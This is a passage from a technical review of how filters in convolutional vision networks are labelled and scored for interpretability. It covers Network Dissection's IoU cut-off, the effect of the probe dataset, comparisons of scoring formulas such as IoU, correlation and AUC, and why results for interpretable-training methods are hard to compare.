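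The two positions concern different uses of the score. If the order of the networks is stable, the cut-off is good enough for comparing them, but a stable order does not justify calling a particular filter a "lamp detector". Freiesleben is right that such a name needs a better reason than an IoU just above 0.04. His reading of the low scores is less convincing. He takes an IoU of 0.30 to mean that the filter and the concept match by only 30%, but this ignores the highest possible score, which is 0.33 for a concept that covers 1.5% of the pixels.

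The larger problem is that the 0.04 cut-off is stricter for concepts that cover more of the pixels. If a concept covers 10% of the pixels, at least 81% of the filter's active region has to lie on it, compared with 4.6% for a concept that covers 0.1%. The cut-off may therefore be why a layer has many detectors for small objects and few for colours.

A small change in the cut-off can also change the number of detectors a lot. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) lists the scores of 123 filters that passed 0.04 on two sets of labelled images. On one of these sets, ADE20K, about three in ten of the filters scored below 0.05, so raising the cut-off from 0.04 to 0.05 would remove them. These scores come from a single network, so they do not contradict the claim that the order of networks is stable. Testing that claim would require counting the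 detectors of several networks at several cut-offs.

### Two probe datasets, two sets of labels

Ramaswamy and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether filters keep their labels when the probe dataset changes. They took a ResNet-18 trained on Places365 and ran Network Dissection on it twice, once with 19,733 of Broden's images from ADE20K and once with 10,103 from Pascal. These are five of the filters:

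| Filter | ADE20K label | IoU | Pascal label | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | plant | 0.082 | potted plant | 0.194 |
| 318 | computer | 0.079 | TV | 0.251 |
| 239 | pool table | 0.069 | horse | 0.171 |
| 257 | tent | 0.042 | bus | 0.279 |
| 446 | pool table | 0.193 | TV | 0.086 |

Ramaswamy and colleagues consider the labels of the first two filters similar and those of the other three very different. Of the 123 filters that passed the cut-off on both datasets, 69 received very different labels. (The main text gives 60, but the appendix, which lists every filter, gives 69.)

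One possible explanation is that these filters are polysemantic and each dataset reveals only one of the two concepts they respond to. Ramaswamy and colleagues reject this because only 7 of the 69 filters had an IoU above 0.04 for both concepts. But a filter can also fail this test because a concept is rare. Dogs appear in 12.0% of the Pascal images but only 0.5% of those from ADE20K. A concept must cover at least 0.02% of all pixels in a dataset for any filter to pass, so dogs would have to fill 4% of the ADE20K images in which they appear, on average. If they are smaller, even a filter that outlines every dog perfectly will fail. Some of the 69 filters may therefore respond to both concepts despite failing the test. This makes the experiment weak evidence about polysemantic filters, though it is still strong evidence that labels depend on the probe dataset.

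The same scene type can also look different in the two datasets. Bedrooms in Pascal tend to show a person or an animal on a bed, while ADE20K usually shows the whole room. To measure how well each dataset suits the network, Ramaswamy and colleagues retrained its final layer on the probe images to reproduce the original predictions. The new layer agreed with the original on 75.7% of ADE20K images and 63.7% of Pascal images. This suggests that ADE20K is closer to the network's training images, though still quite different from them.

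Using mixtures of filters does not remove the dependence on the labelled images. For each of 32 concepts, Ramaswamy and colleagues fitted one direction in the network's activations on ADE20K and another on Pascal. The two directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.078, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Each predicted its concept fairly well on its own dataset. But this is weaker evidence than the changed labels, because very different directions can make similar predictions when the activations of many filters rise and fall together.

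A layer's average score can stay the same while the labels assigned to its filters change. La Rosa and colleagues report an average IoU of 0.05 for Network Dissection with both ADE20K and Pascal. So two researchers using these two datasets could agree on how interpretable a layer is but disagree on what most of its filters detect.

Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend probe images that resemble the training images. This is difficult because few large datasets have labels for many concepts. The 2020 version of Network Dissection avoids this difficulty, but its labels are less reliable.

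### Filters without a suitable label

Choosing different images doesn't help if the vocabulary lacks the right concept. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a filter for "the corner of a room", which Broden has no label for. Such a filter will either score below the cut-off or be labelled as something that often appears in corners.

A concept can also be narrower than the label. Zhou and colleagues mention a filter that responds to the legs of wooden stools, which would have a low IoU with "chair". Suppose stool legs cover 0.05% of the pixels and chairs 2%, and the filter is active on all the stool legs but on no other part of a chair. With its own label, the filter would score 0.0005/0.005 = 0.10 and count as a detector. With "chair", it scores

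0.0005 / (0.005 + 0.02 − 0.0005) = 0.02

and does not count. A training method that makes filters more specific could therefore lower the number of detectors.

A larger vocabulary does not necessarily solve this, because some labels name things that are hard for networks to recognise. Ramaswamy and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict Broden's concepts from the activations of a ResNet-18, and scored the classifiers by average precision, adjusted so that rare and common categories are comparable. The median was 7.6% for the concepts and 37.5% for the scene categories of Places365. For example, the bathroom scene scored 43.3% and the shower concept 18.8%. Many labels in the vocabulary may therefore have little chance of matching a filter. The low scores could also reflect a lack of examples, since some concepts appear in only a few images.

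### What enlarging the map does to the outline

Even when the label is right, the active region rarely matches the concept's outline exactly. The part of the image that activates a filter may lie away from the centre of its receptive field, and Zhou and colleagues estimate that this can shift the enlarged map by a few pixels.

For a square object n pixels wide and an active region of the same size, a sideways shift of d pixels gives

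IoU = (n − d)/(n + d).

A shift of 4 pixels reduces the IoU to 0.92 for an object 100 pixels wide and to 0.67 for one 20 pixels wide.

The coarseness of the map often matters more. In a 7×7 feature map for an image 224 pixels wide, each cell stands for 32 pixels. If one active cell produces a region of about that width around a lamp 10 pixels wide, the IoU in that image is roughly 10²/32² = 0.10, even though the filter responded in the right place. Small objects lower a filter's IoU in two ways, and both effects are larger in networks with coarse maps.

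### Checking labels on new images

If a label depends on the probe images, one remedy is to check it on images from another source. *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* (Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler, 2026) did this for 64 neurons in a dense layer near the output of an InceptionV3 that classified ten kinds of scene from the SUN2012 dataset. Each of these neurons gives a single number for the entire image, unlike a convolutional filter, so the results apply to filters only indirectly.

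For each neuron, the researchers separated the images with at least 80% of the highest activation from those with at most 20%. In a step called concept induction, a program then searched a hierarchy of concepts taken from Wikipedia for a description that fitted the first group but not the second. Concept induction uses the names of the objects in each image but not their outlines. The program scored each description by its coverage, the share of images that the description placed in the correct group.

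Sen Sarma and colleagues checked each label by searching Google Images for it and retrieving up to 100 pictures. They used four fifths of the pictures as the main test set and confirmed the label if at least 80% of these activated the neuron. They confirmed labels for 32 of the 64 neurons. On the remaining fifth of the pictures, 29 of these 32 neurons responded significantly more strongly to their own concept than to pictures for other labels. An earlier study with ADE20K confirmed 19 neurons by the same procedure, but it used a different network, ResNet50V2, so the increase may come from the network, the images or both.

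The 80% criterion is less strict than it sounds. Sen Sarma and colleagues do not say how high a neuron's activation has to be, but their results suggest that any value above zero counts, because a neuron's median activation on other pictures is above zero exactly when more than half of those pictures count as activating it. In the smaller set, the "fence" neuron was active for all pictures of fences but also for 79% of the other pictures. The "crosswalk" neuron was much more specific, as it was active for 95% of crosswalk pictures and 23% of the others. Five of the 32 confirmed neurons fell below 80% in this set, though some of these results could be due to chance, since there were only 20 pictures per label.

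Six of the confirmed neurons had the label "snowy mountain", which is also one of the network's ten output classes, so they may simply have learned to recognise the class. The web search still tests whether a neuron responds to its concept in pictures from elsewhere, which an IoU on the original images cannot do. The results for pictures of other things are just as important, because a neuron that is active for almost everything would also pass the 80% criterion.

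## Which formulas for matching a filter to a concept pass basic checks?

IoU is one of many formulas for measuring how well a label fits a filter. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) compared 18 such formulas from 19 studies. Most did not reliably distinguish a correct label from one that was much too broad or much too narrow.

### Two lists of numbers

Nearly all the formulas take two lists as input, each with one entry per image. The first list, a, records how strongly each image activates the filter. The second, c, records whether the image shows the concept, either as 1 or 0 or as a probability. Network Dissection also fits this scheme, but its lists have one entry per pixel.

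Oikarinen and colleagues call this framework NeuronEval. Evaluations within it can differ in the formula, the source of the labels, whether they use images or pixels, and the probe dataset. Published evaluations often differ in several of these at once, but with the framework researchers can change the formula and keep the rest fixed. The framework does not cover a filter's effect on the network's output, which ablation measures.

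| Score | Definition |
|---|---|
| Label's recall | share of the active images that show the concept |
| Label's precision | share of the images with the concept that activate the filter |
| F1 | 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall) |
| Correlation (Pearson) | Σ(aᵢ − ā)(cᵢ − c̄) / (n·σ_a·σ_c) |
| Cosine similarity | Σaᵢcᵢ / (‖a‖·‖c‖) |
| Mean activation difference | mean activation with the concept, minus mean activation without it |
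| Activation AUC | chance that a random image with the concept activates the filter more than a random image without it |
| Label AUC | chance that a random active image has a higher value in c than a random inactive one |
| AUPRC | area under the curve of precision against recall as the cut-off on c varies |

Both versions of AUC count a tie as half, so 0.5 is chance level. Oikarinen and colleagues call the activation AUC "inverse AUC" and the label AUC "AUC".

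The terms precision and recall also swap meanings here. In the cat filter example, the share of active cells that were on the head was the filter's precision. The same kind of share is now the label's recall, because Oikarinen and colleagues treat the label as a prediction of when the filter is active.

### A filter for pets

Suppose a probe dataset has six pictures, of a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A filter is active on the first three and on nothing else. Oikarinen and colleagues score four possible labels for it:

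| Label | Pictures with the label | Of these, active | Precision | Recall | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pet | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 6 | 3 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 |
| dog | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| cat | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

"Pet" and "animal" both get perfect recall, and "pet", "dog" and "cat" all get perfect precision. Only IoU ranks "pet" above the other three concepts. Raters who see only this filter's top images could therefore accept "animal" as readily as "pet".

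### Deleting labels and adding false ones

Oikarinen and colleagues turned this example into two checks. Both start from the correct label for a filter and damage the list c:

- The missing labels test changes each 1 in the list to 0 with probability ½, which imitates a label that is too narrow.
- The extra labels test gives the label to random other images until about twice as many have it, which imitates a label that is too broad.

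A sensible score should fall in both checks. The first check also matters for polysemantic filters. If a filter responds equally often to cats and cars, the label "cat" covers only half of what activates it, just as if half the correct labels were missing.

The researchers ran the checks on eight sets of real units from vision and language models. Two sets contained filters from the last convolutional layers of a ResNet-50 and a ResNet-18, with each filter's output reduced to one number per image. Most of the others contained output units, whose correct label is known. The researchers also simulated filters that match their concept perfectly and are active on between 0.01% and 49.9% of the images.

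A formula passes if the score falls by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for over 90% of the units in every test. These are the average shares of real units whose score fell:

| Formula | Labels deleted | Labels added | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | passes |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | passes |
| AUPRC | 95.6% | 99.5% | passes |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | passes |
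| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | passes |
| Label's recall | 98.7% | 0.0% | fails |
| Label AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% | fails |
| Correlation, top-and-random sample | 87.8% | 60.3% | fails |
| Label's precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | fails |
| Mean activation difference | 59.8% | 99.3% | fails |
| Activation AUC | 52.8% | 100.0% | fails |

No other formula clearly passed. One of the two inconclusive cases closely resembles the measure in CLIP-Dissect, which passes or fails depending on its settings.

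The random changes only crudely imitate real labels, so Oikarinen and colleagues repeated the checks on one network with actual subclasses and superclasses from WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning. The same five formulas passed.

### How independent are the five that pass?

F1 equals 2·IoU/(1 + IoU), so the two always rank labels in the same order. Correlation is cosine similarity after subtracting the mean from each list. Without that subtraction, adding a constant to every activation changes the score. Oikarinen and colleagues added 1 to the activations of units trained to detect features of birds. In their table, cosine similarity's performance at picking out the correct labels fell from 0.90 to 0.04, where 1 is perfect. (The text gives 0.99 and 0.01.) Correlation was unaffected. The next layer can easily cancel such a constant, so the researchers recommend correlation over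 cosine similarity.

IoU and F1 pass on average but not in every setting. For the output units of a ResNet-18 trained on scenes, deleting labels lowered them in only 56.8% of cases, possibly because IoU is close to the label's precision (the share of labelled images that activate the filter) when a filter is active on far fewer images than the label covers. Suppose 100 images have the label, 20 activate the filter and 18 do both, so the IoU is 18/102 = 0.18. If 50 labels remain after deletion, including nine of the 18, the IoU falls to 9/61 = 0.15. But if 11 of the 18 keep their label, it rises to 11/59 = 0.19. Most of the tests used only one random deletion per unit, so chance could affect the result.

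The results for hidden filters may also favour IoU. Nobody knows the correct labels of these filters, so the researchers used the label with the highest IoU as the correct one. IoU then scored almost 100% on both checks.

A second comparison used mostly output units and measured how consistently each formula ranked correct labels above incorrect ones. Correlation did best, averaging 0.88 out of 1, followed by cosine similarity (0.87), AUPRC (0.84), and IoU and F1 (both 0.81). The label AUC scored 0.77, the activation AUC 0.76, the mean activation difference 0.70 and recall 0.67. Oikarinen and colleagues warn that hidden filters may differ systematically from output units, so this comparison is weaker evidence about convolutional filters.

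### Sampling the top images

Correlation fails if researchers compute it on a sample that consists half of top images and half of random ones. Oikarinen and colleagues tested samples with 25 images of each kind. If a concept appears in 0.1% of all images, the extra labels test adds false labels to about another 0.1%. The chance that 25 random images include at least one of these is

1 − 0.999²⁵ = 2.5%.

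The calculation does not use the other false labels. For concepts this rare, the score fell in 2.7% of simulated cases, which agrees with this estimate.

A study can sample more top images as long as the calculation gives them correspondingly less weight. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025), a crowdsourced study of labels, uses correlation because it passes these checks.

### Why AUC fails for rare concepts

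Suppose the six animal pictures are part of a larger dataset with 994 pictures of furniture, none of which activates the pets filter. The activation AUC then changes as follows:

| Label | IoU | Activation AUC, 6 images | Activation AUC, 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 0.875 | 0.9995 |
| cat | 0.33 | 0.800 | 0.9990 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The activation AUC compares every image that has the label with every image that lacks it. For "dog", the cat is the only image without the label that activates the filter. It is one of four such images without the label in the set of six, but one of 998 in the set of 1,000. Nearly all the comparisons in the larger set are with furniture images, which don't activate the filter, so the cat hardly affects the AUC. IoU ignores images that neither activate the filter nor have the label, so adding furniture doesn't change it.

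For an ideal filter that is active on a share γ of the images, deleting half the labels lowers the activation AUC by

γ / (2(2 − γ)).

Each class in ImageNet's validation set makes up 0.1% of the images, so AUC falls by only 0.00025, whereas IoU falls by 0.5 however rare the concept is. The cut-off of 0.001 for a noticeable drop is arbitrary, and AUC would pass for more concepts with a lower one. But AUC would still fail for some concepts under any fixed cut-off, because its drop approaches zero as concepts become rarer.

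Such a small difference can easily disappear in real activations. Suppose the two dogs have an activation of 5, the cat 4, one armchair 4.5 and all other pictures 0. The AUC is now higher for the narrower label, "dog" (1), than for "pet" (0.9997), because the armchair activates the filter more than the cat does. The correlation is still higher for "pet" (0.87) than for "dog" (0.76).

The label AUC has the opposite weakness. With 1,000 images, it is 0.9985 for "animal" because only three of the 997 inactive images show animals. Oikarinen and colleagues classify the two-image test by Zimmermann and colleagues as roughly this kind of score. A participant who thought the pets filter responded to all animals would usually choose the right image, because the weakly activating one would rarely show an animal.

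### The case for AUC

*Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (Bykov, Kopf and colleagues, 2023) uses the activation AUC in INVERT, its method for labelling units. INVERT averages each feature map into one number per image and searches for the concept, or logical combination of concepts, with the highest AUC.

Bykov and colleagues give several reasons for this choice. AUC needs only a label for each image, not outlines, so it also works for units that have no feature map. The search is faster than with pixel masks. AUC also has a standard significance test, whereas the IoUs in Network Dissection are often so small that they could be due to chance. AUC also needs no activation threshold, though they do not state this advantage explicitly.

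The significance test is weaker evidence for a label than it seems, because INVERT applies it to the label it has already chosen as the best of many. With 1,105 candidate concepts and the usual significance level of 0.05, about 55 concepts would pass the test by chance if the filter responded at random. Bykov and colleagues do not mention correcting for this.

Their main example against IoU is filter 205 in the third block of layers of a ResNet18 trained on scenes. The concept with the highest IoU for this filter is "car", and the one with the highest AUC is "ocean". Images of cars activate the filter only weakly on average. "Ocean" has an IoU of 0, yet images of oceans are among those that activate the filter most.

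This is good evidence that "car" is a poor label, but Network Dissection would not have called the filter a car detector anyway. The best IoUs for the 256 filters in this layer have a mean of 0.012 and a standard deviation of 0.001. A single filter at the usual cut-off of 0.04 would have made the standard deviation larger than 0.001, so none reached it. The example shows what can happen when researchers use the highest IoU without a cut-off. Nor does it establish that "ocean" is the right label, since the filter may respond to a broader category that includes oceans.

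Bykov and colleagues noticed that, without a restriction, the label with the highest AUC was usually a single class with few images, so they let the user set a minimum size for the concept. For one filter, INVERT found a formula for recreational vehicles, trailer trucks and garbage trucks, which covered 0.3% of the images and had an AUC of 0.96. With a minimum of 1%, it found a formula for public transport and motor vehicles other than cars, which covered 1.6% and had an AUC of 0.82.

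Labels that combine concepts show signs of the same problem. In the last block of the ResNet18, allowing two concepts instead of one raised the average AUC from 0.90 to 0.997, while the average IoU of the same labels fell from 0.006 to 0.002. The search probably combined concepts to pick out a few images that the filter happened to respond to strongly.

INVERT correctly named 73–87% of the output units of three ImageNet classifiers, compared with 19–20% for Network Dissection. But Network Dissection compares where a unit is active with the outline of a concept, and these units give only one number per image. On two networks that locate objects in the image, the methods were almost equal, with 98.8% correct against 95.1% on one and 95.2% each on the other.

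Most of the arguments for AUC are that it doesn't need outlines or thresholds. Correlation doesn't need them either, works with the same image labels and passes both checks, so it is usually the better choice for judging a single label. AUC's one advantage over correlation is that it depends only on the order of the activations, so a few extreme values cannot dominate it. AUC is therefore still useful alongside a score that penalises narrow labels. Spearman correlation also uses only the order, but it failed both checks.

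### Generated images in CoSy

Labels such as "red fruit on a table" may have no ready-made set of test images. *CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) therefore generates images from the label with a text-to-image model and runs them through the network, along with a control set of real photographs. It then computes two scores, the activation AUC between the two sets and the difference in mean activation divided by the standard deviation of the control activations.

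For 50 output units of a ResNet18, the correct labels had an average AUC of 0.98 and a mean activation difference of 6.46, compared with 0.47 and −0.11 for random labels. This confirms that the generated images resemble the concepts closely enough to activate the right units. But random labels are easy to reject, and the test did not include nearly correct labels, such as "dog" for a pets filter.

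The scores for hidden units in a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet show how the choice of formula can affect a comparison of labelling methods. MILAN, the third method in the table, uses a model that writes descriptions of images:

| Labelling method | AUC | Mean activation difference |
|---|---|---|
| INVERT | 0.96 | 4.62 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.95 | 4.98 |
| MILAN | 0.44 | −0.08 |

INVERT ranks first by AUC, and CLIP-Dissect ranks first by the mean activation difference. Kopf and colleagues acknowledge that AUC may favour INVERT because INVERT uses AUC to choose its labels. They also suggest that MILAN scores low partly because some of its labels, such as "white areas", are abstract and hard to turn into a picture.

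Both of CoSy's formulas fail the missing labels test, but Oikarinen and colleagues explain why they suit generated images. The control photographs count as not showing the concept, although some of them do. Some correct labels are therefore always missing, so it helps if missing labels hardly change the score. The disadvantage is that choosing too narrow a label also hardly lowers the score. For the pets filter, the label "dog" would produce pictures of dogs, all of which activate the filter, and the few cats among the control photographs would barely lower the AUC.

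One remedy is to measure precision on generated images and recall on real ones, then combine them into F1. Oikarinen and colleagues also combined the two versions of AUC with the same formula, 2xy/(x + y). The combined score passed both checks on simulated filters, but on the hidden filters of a ResNet-50, deleting labels lowered it in 89.1% of cases, just short of the required 90%.

### Which scores recent studies use

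Papers from 2026 have not settled on one formula. *LINE* (2026), a labelling method for vision networks, uses both CoSy scores. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) also measures AUC and mean activation on generated images, but adds the correlation between activations and SigLIP labels on real images. This combination is better because correlation can reveal a label that is too narrow. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) adds another score to its comparison, the mean activation rate, for layers whose correct labels are unknown.

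La Rosa and Gilpin report activation coverage, the share of a filter's activations that fall inside the labelled regions. This is the label's recall measured in pixels, so on its own it would favour labels that cover too much of the image.

*Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) calls NeuronEval a good starting point but says that it lacks rigorous theory. It derives limits on how much a label's score can differ between the probe images and new ones. It also proposes a method for finding a set of plausible labels for a unit, with a statistical guarantee, instead of a single label. The paper thus addresses how reliable a score is when data is limited, which the two checks do not test.

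### Ranking labels and ranking networks

Oikarinen and colleagues say that a reliable formula must pass both checks, but that passing does not guarantee that it is reliable. Both checks keep the filter fixed and change only its label. Passing is therefore evidence that a formula ranks the labels for one filter sensibly, but not that it ranks filters or networks correctly by interpretability.

IoU passes both checks, but its highest possible score depends on how many pixels the concept covers. A filter matched to a smaller concept can therefore score higher than one matched to a larger concept, even if more of its activity falls outside its concept.

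Two formulas that pass can also disagree about which layer is better. Here are two invented layers with two filters each:

| Layer | IoU of each filter | Mean IoU | F1 of each filter | Mean F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90, 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.95, 0.18 | 0.56 |
| B | 0.48, 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.65, 0.65 | 0.65 |

Layer A has a higher mean IoU than layer B but a lower mean F1, even though the two formulas always give the same best label for a filter.

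## Why are scores for different training methods hard to compare?

*A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* treats interpretable CNNs, class-specific gates and compositional CNNs as one family of methods for making filters clearer. The published results can't be used to rank these methods, because nearly every one has its own score and the experiments differ in their images, layers and baselines.

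### Grouped filters and whitened axes

The compositional CNN by Shen and colleagues divides the filters of one layer into K groups and trains the filters in each group to respond to the same part or region. The similarity of filters i and j is

s_ij = ρ_ij + 1,

where ρ_ij is the correlation between their feature maps over the training images. The loss is

Loss = −Σ_k (total similarity within group k) / (total similarity between group k and all filters).

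Suppose there are K = 5 groups of equal size. If no two filters are correlated, the loss is about −1. If the filters within each group are identical and the groups are uncorrelated, each group's fraction is 2/(K + 1) = 1/3 and the loss is −1.67. After each pass through the training images, a clustering step reassigns the filters to groups.

Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020), in *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, choose in advance which channel should stand for which concept. Their method replaces batch normalisation in one layer with the operation

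z → QᵀW(z − μ).

Here z holds the activations at one location and μ is their mean. The matrix W makes the channels uncorrelated and gives each a variance of 1. Rotating the result preserves both properties, so the method can use any rotation Q. Every 20 batches, it adjusts Q so that pictures of aeroplanes produce high activations on the "airplane" channel, pictures of beds on the "bed" channel, and so on. The rotation test in Network Dissection does the opposite, using a random rotation to destroy such an alignment.

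Concept whitening needs labelled pictures of each concept, and the experiments assigned only three or seven concepts at a time. Each channel is named after the concept it was trained to represent, but it may respond to something else. When Chen and colleagues applied the method to the second layer of a ResNet-18, the images that most activated the "airplane" channel mostly showed white or grey objects on a blue background.

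### The experiments side by side

Newer methods have added further scores. *NM-Hebb* (Miličević and Grbić, 2025) first trains a network with a term that pulls each filter's mean activation towards the mean of its weights, then trains it on pairs of images to make its outputs for images of the same class more similar. *ConwayNet* (2026) adds lateral inhibition, in which active units suppress their neighbours. It compares the saliency of the object with that of the background, where saliency is how strongly the network's answer depends on each pixel. Ranka, Pandere and D'souza (2026), in *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity*, train vision transformers with a loss based on the spatial arrangement of units.

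| Method | Score | Images | Layer | Architectures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretable CNN (Zhang and colleagues) | Part interpretability, location instability, semantic purity | VOC Part, Animal-Part, CUB200-2011 | Last convolutional layer and one added above it | AlexNet, VGG-M, VGG-S, VGG-16 |
| Class-specific gates (Liang and colleagues) | Mutual information score | CIFAR-10, ImageNet, six VOC animals | Last convolutional layer | ResNet-18, -20, -152 |
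| Compositional CNN (Shen and colleagues) | Inconsistency, diversity | VOC Part, Helen faces | Last convolutional layer in VGG and DenseNet, an earlier one in ResNet | VGG-13, -16; ResNet-18, -50; DenseNet-121, -161 |
| Concept whitening (Chen and colleagues) | AUC of each concept's channel | Cropped objects from COCO | Any one layer with batch normalisation | VGG-16; ResNet-18, -50; DenseNet-161 |
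| NM-Hebb (Miličević and Grbić) | Normalised mutual information of clusters of images | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | Layer before the output | Five, from VGG-11 to DenseNet-121 |
| *ConwayNet* | Saliency on object against background | MNIST and similar small images | None, only input pixels | Small CNN, fully connected network |
| Topographic loss (Ranka and colleagues) | Monosemanticity of neurons, effect of unit clusters on the output | ImageNet-100 | Transformer layers | Vision transformer |

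The next table shows the comparisons behind the scores for the convolutional networks. Accuracy changes are in percentage points.

| Method | Baseline | Repeated training runs | Accuracy change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretable CNN | Original network, in some tests also one with an extra ordinary layer | None reported | VGG-16: −3.3 for one animal, +1.9 for six |
| Class-specific gates | Standard training, with different layers frozen on VOC | None reported for the score | CIFAR-10: +0.2; ImageNet: −1.9 |
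| Compositional CNN | Ordinary network with different padding | None reported | VGG-16: −1.5 for one animal, −2.2 for six |
| Concept whitening | Pretrained network, best single filter for each concept | Five for accuracy | Places365: −0.6 to +0.2 |
| NM-Hebb | Standard training | – | +2 to +10 on CIFAR-10 |
| ConwayNet | Plain network, networks with blur instead of inhibition | Five in one comparison, one in others | – |

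Researchers rarely train a network several times to see how much its interpretability score varies. The error bars on Chen and colleagues' AUC graphs come from splitting the test images into five parts, so they show how much the score depends on the choice of test images, not how much it would vary if the network were trained again. Liang and colleagues trained 20 gated ResNet-20 networks to find out how many filters a class typically uses, but they give only one mutual information score for this architecture, with no measure of spread.

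### The same name for different calculations

IoU has at least three meanings in these papers. Bau and colleagues pool the pixels of the whole probe dataset and require an IoU above 0.04. Zhang and colleagues compute an IoU for each image and report the share of images in which it exceeds 0.2. Liang and colleagues average the per-image overlap between a filter's feature map and the whole object, and report 0.47 for cats with gates and 0.38 without them.

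Two invented filters show how much this matters. Suppose 100 images each contain a head that covers 1,000 pixels.

- Filter A is active on 1,000 pixels in 60 of these images and shares 400 with the head each time. The IoU in these images is 400/1,600 = 0.25, so its part interpretability is 0.60. It is also active on 500,000 pixels in pictures of other things. Its pooled IoU is 24,000/636,000 = 0.038, so it is not a concept detector.
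- Filter B is active on 1,000 pixels in all 100 images, shares 250 with the head each time and is silent elsewhere. The IoU is 250/1,750 = 0.14 in every image and also when pooled. It is a concept detector, but its part interpretability is 0.

The two scores rank the two filters in opposite orders, although both are based on IoU and use the same images of heads.

The term "mutual information" is just as ambiguous. Liang and colleagues measure it between a filter's activation and a class, while Zhang and colleagues' filter loss uses the mutual information between a feature map and the location of a part. In NM-Hebb, normalised mutual information measures how well clusters of images match the classes and does not involve single filters.

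Even scores with the same formula may have different scales. Shen and colleagues' inconsistency score is an entropy, so its maximum depends on the number of concepts. The maximum is log 3 = 1.10 for faces, log 5 = 1.61 for birds and log 12 = 2.48 for a network that classifies six animals. Shen and colleagues also merge a cat's tail with its torso, whereas Zhang and colleagues count the tail as a separate part in the same dataset.

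Even results for the same method are hard to combine. *Improving Network Interpretability via Explanation Consistency Evaluation* (2024), for example, trains the compositional CNN on CUB200-2011 with different weights for the training images, and measures interpretability by mean IoU instead of inconsistency and diversity.

Figures can also change meaning when later papers cite them. *LMPNet for Weakly-supervised Keypoint Discovery* (2025) cites Bau and colleagues as finding that only 71% of the filters in AlexNet are interpretable. The 71% is probably the share of the fifth layer's automatic labels that raters accepted, not a share of all filters.

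### Different layers, masks and baselines

Object and part detectors are more common near a network's output, so the choice of layer can change a score without any change in training. Miličević and Grbić apply their filter term to a layer in the first block of VGG-11 but to the last depthwise convolution of MobileNet-v2. Shen and colleagues train the last convolutional layer of VGG and DenseNet but an earlier layer of ResNet. These choices may be justified, but they make it hard to tell which architecture suits a method best.

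In the interpretable CNN, the added layer and the mask alone produced much of the improvement in location instability, but the tables of part interpretability do not control for either.

Other baselines differ less visibly:

- When Liang and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-152 on VOC animals, they froze the network up to its second block of layers for standard training and up to its third for training with gates. They also used a learning rate 100 times higher in the passes with gates.
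- Shen and colleagues started their compositional CNNs from the trained ordinary networks, so the compositional versions had more training in total. They also changed how the network fills in the borders of its feature maps.
- Chen and colleagues gave the network with concept whitening one more pass through the training images and compared it with the original pretrained network.

Five accuracies that Shen and colleagues report for VGG-16 and its interpretable version match those in Zhang and colleagues' paper to two decimal places, and were probably taken from it. If so, the table compares a compositional CNN that has batch normalisation with an interpretable CNN that does not, because Shen and colleagues added batch normalisation to their own VGG-16.

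*ConwayNet* includes a better kind of control because it compares its method with simpler changes to the same network. To test whether lateral inhibition itself matters, it replaces inhibition with a blur of the input or output. In a fully connected network, the saliency measure was +0.72 with inhibition, +0.07 to +0.36 with a blur and +0.30 with neither. Each figure comes from a single network.

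### Residual networks and wide layers

Zhang and colleagues left out residual networks, one of the most common types of convolutional network, because of their skip connections. Shen and colleagues later used Zhang's method to train interpretable versions of ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121, which also connects layers that are not neighbours. On single animals from VOC Part, this lowered the accuracy of ResNet-18 from 97.8% to 93.3% and that of DenseNet-121 from 98.3% to 96.6%. The compositional versions reached 96.9% and 97.5%. Zhang's method can therefore run on such networks, but we can't tell from its accuracy whether skip connections make its filters harder to interpret.

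The experiments with a widened AlexNet suggested that wider layers get higher detector counts. This is a particular problem when comparing methods that change the number of channels. *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* splits a channel that responds to several concepts into one channel for each, so the count can rise only because the layer has more channels.

Some researchers score learned directions instead of filters, and they choose how many directions to learn. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence in Deep Vision Networks* (2025) learns 512 directions in a ResNet-18. Network Dissection counts 407 of them as detectors, but these detectors cover only 269 concepts, 165 of which are scenes. The number of detectors can't exceed the number of directions, so a fair comparison with filters would use equal numbers of both.

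### From cropped animals to ordinary photographs

Many of these experiments use images that are small or cropped around one object. Liang and colleagues' VOC experiment, for example, has 3,644 training images of six kinds of animal, each resized to 128×128 pixels. Parts are easy to label in such images, but the images lack much of what makes ordinary photographs difficult, such as several objects in the same scene.

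The methods may depend on this simplicity. Zhang and colleagues' filter loss assumes that each image contains a single target object and that different classes don't share parts. In a photo of a street with five cars, a filter that detected every wheel would have many peaks, and the loss would penalise all but one. Cars and trucks both have wheels, which would violate the second assumption.

Shen and colleagues acknowledge that with many classes, each class gets very few filters, which makes the filters less interpretable, so they ran their multi-class tests only on the six animal classes in VOC Part. A layer of 512 filters has about 85 for each of six classes, but only about half a filter for each of 1,000. Success with six animals is therefore weak evidence that the method would work on ImageNet.

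Concept whitening is an exception, since Chen and colleagues tested its accuracy on the 365 scene categories of Places365. But they computed the AUC on cropped objects from COCO, where the network only had to separate one type of object from the other 79.

### When many filters follow the same part

An average over filters can rise while the layer becomes more repetitive. Here is an invented layer with four filters:

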